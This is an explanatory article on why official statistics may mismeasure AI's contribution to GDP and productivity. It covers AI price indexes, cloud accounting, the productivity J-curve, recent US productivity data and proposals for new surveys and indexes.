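The next year, the law firm spends $12 million on AI and sells $105 million of legal services, with no change in legal prices. Statisticians at first assume that AI prices haven't changed either. They then correct the AI price index to show a fall of 40%, close to Zhu's hedonic estimate. All amounts are in millions of dollars at year-1 prices:

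| | Year 1 | Year 2, first estimate | Year 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's real output | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Legal services sold to households | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| AI services used by the law firm | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Law firm's real value added | 90 | 93 | 85 |
| GDP | 100 | 105 | 105 |

The correction adds $8 million to the AI company's real output and $8 million to the law firm's real inputs. GDP stays at $105 million, because legal services are the only final product and households bought the same amount of them either way.

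If working hours are the same in both years, the correction raises the AI company's measured productivity growth from 20% to 100%. It turns the law firm's 3.3% gain into a 5.6% loss, because the firm now seems to have used twice as much AI to produce only 5% more legal work. This is why real AI output can grow by over 2,000% a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate, while GDP grows by a few per cent.

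The cancellation works only if statisticians use the same price index for the seller's output and the buyer's input. If they corrected only the AI company's output, they would count the $8 million as extra GDP.

### When a better AI price index changes GDP

The correction does raise GDP if the AI company sells to a final buyer. If households had spent the $12 million on chatbots, the correction would raise real consumption from $12 million to $20 million, and there would be no law firm's inputs to subtract. The same is true of exports.

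It also raises GDP when the buyer records an investment, such as a three-year software licence. The buyer then also has more capital, so part of the gain in output per hour comes from that capital, and total factor productivity rises by less than labour productivity. With imported servers, a correction raises real investment and real imports equally, so GDP doesn't change. But American firms turn out to have more computing capital than statisticians thought, so total factor productivity growth is lower.

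So far, household purchases are too small for the correction to matter much. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide sales of AI applications to businesses and households totaled $19 billion in 2025. Even if American households had bought all of them, that would be only about 0.06% of US GDP. Using a price index that falls 40% instead of one that stays flat would then add about 0.03 percentage points to GDP growth that year. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 92%. With that decline, a Fisher index would add about 0.4 percentage points, but this assumes that every customer switches to the cheapest adequate model.

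The price index for the law firm's own work may matter more than the one for AI. Suppose a contract used to take ten hours at $400 an hour, and AI cuts this to five hours. The client's bill falls from $4,000 to $2,000. If statisticians track the price of a lawyer's hour, they see no change in price and conclude that the firm has produced half as much, even though the client gets the same contract. Because hours and measured output have both halved, measured productivity doesn't change even though actual productivity has doubled, and a better AI price index would not correct this error.

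### Gains that official figures can miss

The same problem affects public services when statisticians estimate their output from staff costs. If AI lets a city office process the same permits with fewer people, measured output falls along with hours, so the statistics don't show the productivity gain.

Software that firms build for themselves gets similar treatment. Nobody sells it, so statisticians value it by adding up its costs. Brookings' *Counting AI*, an article by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, warns that this misses improvements in quality. If a firm makes its model twice as useful by fine-tuning it, at no greater recorded cost, its recorded investment stays the same. Coding agents can even make recorded investment fall. Suppose they cut the cost of the programmers' time a bank needs to build a fraud detection system from $2 million to $1 million. Recorded investment halves.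 If the deflator follows programmers' pay, it won't fall to offset this, so statisticians will record half as much real investment for the same system.

Software that firms sell has a market price, but its quality is hard to track. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, builds its software deflator from input costs and matched-model comparisons. Bontadini and colleagues consider this method adequate for older kinds of software, although it understates improvements there too. They put AI software and services at about 6% of the world software market in 2025. Their trial price index for leading AI models falls by 38.5% a year. If official statisticians recorded no price change for that 6%, they would overstate overall software price growth by a little over two percentage points a year.

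AI features added to existing products can look like inflation. Suppose an office suite goes from $30 to $36 a month when the seller adds an AI assistant. A statistician who treats it as the same product records a 20% price rise and no extra output. If the assistant is worth $6 to the buyer, the price at constant quality hasn't risen. This may already be happening. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that software prices have risen recently and that AI features may be part of the reason. Bontadini and colleagues suggest comparing the prices of products such as Microsoft 365 with and without the AI add-on. That would isolate the premium but miss improvements in the add-on itself.

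Firms also build assets that statisticians don't record. Makridis and Brynjolfsson list curated datasets, prompt libraries, internal tests for AI systems and the routines that staff need to use them. They say that firms' spending on building models also mostly counts as a current cost rather than investment. Bontadini and colleagues, however, say that international rules already treat software, research and data that a firm produces for itself as investment, though statisticians measure data incompletely. The rules don't count retraining staff or redesigning work as investment. The amount of investment missing from the statistics therefore depends on how firms divide their spending between code and reorganisation, which nobody has measured.

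### The cloud boundary

A firm that buys a server makes an investment, but if it rents the same computing power through the cloud, it has a current cost and the cloud company records the investment. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the renting firm is in effect using capital that appears on the cloud company's books.

In the example, the law firm's $12 million for AI services would then be mostly rent for capital. Treating it as the law firm's own capital income would raise the firm's value added by up to $12 million and lower the AI company's by the same amount. GDP would stay about the same, but the income would appear in a different industry. An analyst who looks for AI in each industry's capital will find too little in law firms, banks and hospitals and too much in the technology industry.

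GDP does change if the firm uses rented computing to make something that lasts. Suppose the law firm spends $3 million of the $12 million on fine-tuning a model that it will use for several years. That spending is in substance an investment, so statisticians understate GDP by $3 million if they treat it as a current cost.

The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts counts a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware as the user's investment if the user bears the operating risk. It also counts a software licence of a year or more as the licensee's asset, even when the software runs in the cloud. But neither provision covers most AI services, which are sold on short subscriptions or priced by use. Bontadini and colleagues add that statistical offices often can't find out where cloud computing physically takes place, so official guidance recommends recording who pays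 whom instead.

### The productivity J-curve

When firms make large investments that statisticians don't record, measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

Suppose a consulting firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of work for clients a year. In year 2, ten of them reorganise the firm's work around AI instead of serving clients. From year 3 they serve clients again, and the new methods let the firm produce 3% more.

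| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for clients | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.3 million |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | $1.0 million | 0 |
| Recorded output per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $103,000 |
| Output per employee including the investment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% in year 2 and then jumps by 14%, while true productivity doesn't fall in year 2 and then rises by 3%. That 3% is a real gain in output per employee, but statisticians will credit it to total factor productivity because they never recorded the asset that produced it.

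For a whole economy, the error is roughly:

error in total factor productivity growth ≈ (k × growth of unrecorded capital) − (i × growth of unrecorded investment)

Here k is the income from the unrecorded capital as a share of output, and i is the unrecorded investment as a share of output. Suppose firms put 2% of output into such investment and increase it by 30% a year, while the capital already built earns 1% of output and grows by 20% a year. Measured growth is then too low by 0.4 percentage points (0.2 − 0.6). Some years later, the investment has stopped growing, and the capital earns 3% of output and grows by 10% a year. Measured growth is now too high by 0.3 percentage points.

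Chips and data centre buildings don't cause this error, since statisticians record them as investment. It comes from the reorganisation around them.

*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's review for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, cites a study of American manufacturers in which labour productivity fell at first in firms that adopted AI, and later grew. This supports the idea that adoption initially lowers productivity. It is weaker evidence that the early loss reflected investment, because productivity would also dip if the new systems simply disrupted production until the firm had fixed them.

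The theory is also hard to test with national data, because weak productivity growth fits the investment phase and strong growth fits the payoff. Almost any figure is consistent with it unless someone measures the missing investment.

### The latest figures

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the official release of 5 November. Output grew at a rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%. Quarterly figures jump around, so longer periods are a better guide:

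| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2025, annual average | 2.1% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

On 25 November, statisticians raised their estimate of third-quarter GDP growth to 4.3%, and the figure may still rise (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Axios).

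Such revisions can be large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported productivity growth of 2.8% over the four quarters to the end of 2025. The Bureau later cut this to 2.5%, according to the text reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. It also cut the growth rate for the final quarter alone from 2.8% to 1.8%, because it lowered its estimate of output growth and left its estimate of hours unchanged.

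### Whether AI explains the pickup

Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, think AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Their main evidence is that most of the improvement in productivity came before generative AI had spread. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. The economic policy writer James Pethokoukis expects the same, and in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (2026) he found the paper's conclusion unsurprising.

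Brynjolfsson reads the data differently. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Revised payroll figures showed far fewer new jobs than first reported, while output had kept growing. He took this as a sign that firms were starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, as the J-curve predicts.

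Official figures are now lower than his number. The annual average for 2025 is 2.1%, and the figure for the four quarters to the end of the year is 2.5%. High output with few new hires also has explanations other than AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that productivity growth rose from 1.3% a year in 2013 to 2019 to 2.4% since 2022. It attributes this mostly to firms letting go of workers they had kept on during the pandemic in the hope that demand would recover. Output per hour rises when this happens, but only until the surplus workers are gone.

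Industry data offer slightly more evidence that AI has raised productivity. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI. But a few industries accounted for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution. Software, rather than generative AI, may explain part of the pattern. Bontadini and colleagues cite their own forthcoming estimate that making and using software accounts for about half of US labour productivity growth and about half of its acceleration since 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

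The measurement problems above also affect comparisons between industries. If the official AI price index falls too slowly, industries that buy AI look more productive than they are, as the law firm did before the correction. Treating cloud services as a current cost makes the same industries look less productive than they are, and nobody knows which error is larger.

AI could be having an effect that isn't visible in the national figures. Goldschlag cites a survey in which workers' time savings from generative AI came to 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024. If every saved hour had gone into equally productive work, output per hour would have been about 1.4% higher than without AI, or 0.7 percentage points a year over the two years since ChatGPT's release. That would be a large part of the pickup. But workers may overestimate their savings, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of an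 effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. In another survey cited by Goldschlag, about 90% of executives in four countries said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

The evidence so far better supports the Federal Reserve paper's interpretation, but its argument from timing has a gap. Growth could have held steady at about 2% while its causes changed, with the effects of the pandemic fading as those of AI grew. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) also finds no strong evidence of a new era in two standard measures, but notes that the data were similarly mixed early in the productivity surge of the 1990s.

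### Proposals and steps by statistical agencies

Makridis and Brynjolfsson want monthly or quarterly data on who uses AI and how heavily. AI companies already count the tokens their models process. Their proposed AI Intensity Index would convert these counts into a common unit and break them down by customers' industry and region. If productivity jumped in the industries where AI use was growing fastest, AI would be a more likely cause than layoffs. However, the index would also rise if new models used more tokens to give the same answers.

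For the national accounts, they propose separate categories for AI chips, data centres, research and AI services, as well as price indexes that use benchmark scores or reliability to adjust for quality. They would also extend the American Time Use Survey to ask about time saved at home. But statisticians usually value housework by the hours people spend on it, so a chatbot that halves those hours would seem to halve the value of the work.

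Goldschlag's eleven recommendations are mainly about firms and workers. They include asking about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey, adding occupations to quarterly payroll records, and linking firms' answers about AI to their employees' records. These changes would let researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, but none would correct GDP directly.

| Proposal | Error it addresses | Effect on measured GDP |
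|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted AI prices | Real AI output too low | Raises it for sales to final buyers in the US and abroad |
| Recording in-house datasets and systems as investment | Missing assets and the J-curve | Raises it |
| Recording the AI services each industry buys | Productivity credited to the wrong industry | Little or none |
| AI Intensity Index and linked surveys | Productivity gains credited to the wrong cause | None |
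| Separate accounts for households | Unpaid work left out | None, since the accounts stand beside GDP |

The Census Bureau has made the most progress on surveys. In November 2025 it changed the question in its fortnightly business survey from whether firms use AI to produce goods and services to whether they use it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. The new question captures uses such as marketing and accounting that the old one could miss, so this increase in measured adoption comes largely from the change in wording.

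The Bureau also planned to ask firms what they spend on AI in its 2025 Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The answers would help show how much AI each industry uses as an input, which statisticians need for the law firm's side of the calculation. The results will take a while to appear, since by mid-2026 the Bureau had published only those for 2023.

A quality-adjusted price index is harder to introduce than a survey question. Bontadini and colleagues base theirs on capability scores from Epoch AI, a private research group. They point out that statistical agencies would first have to agree with such groups on methods, oversight and how often to update the scores. The choice of benchmarks would also affect the index, as it did Zhu's.
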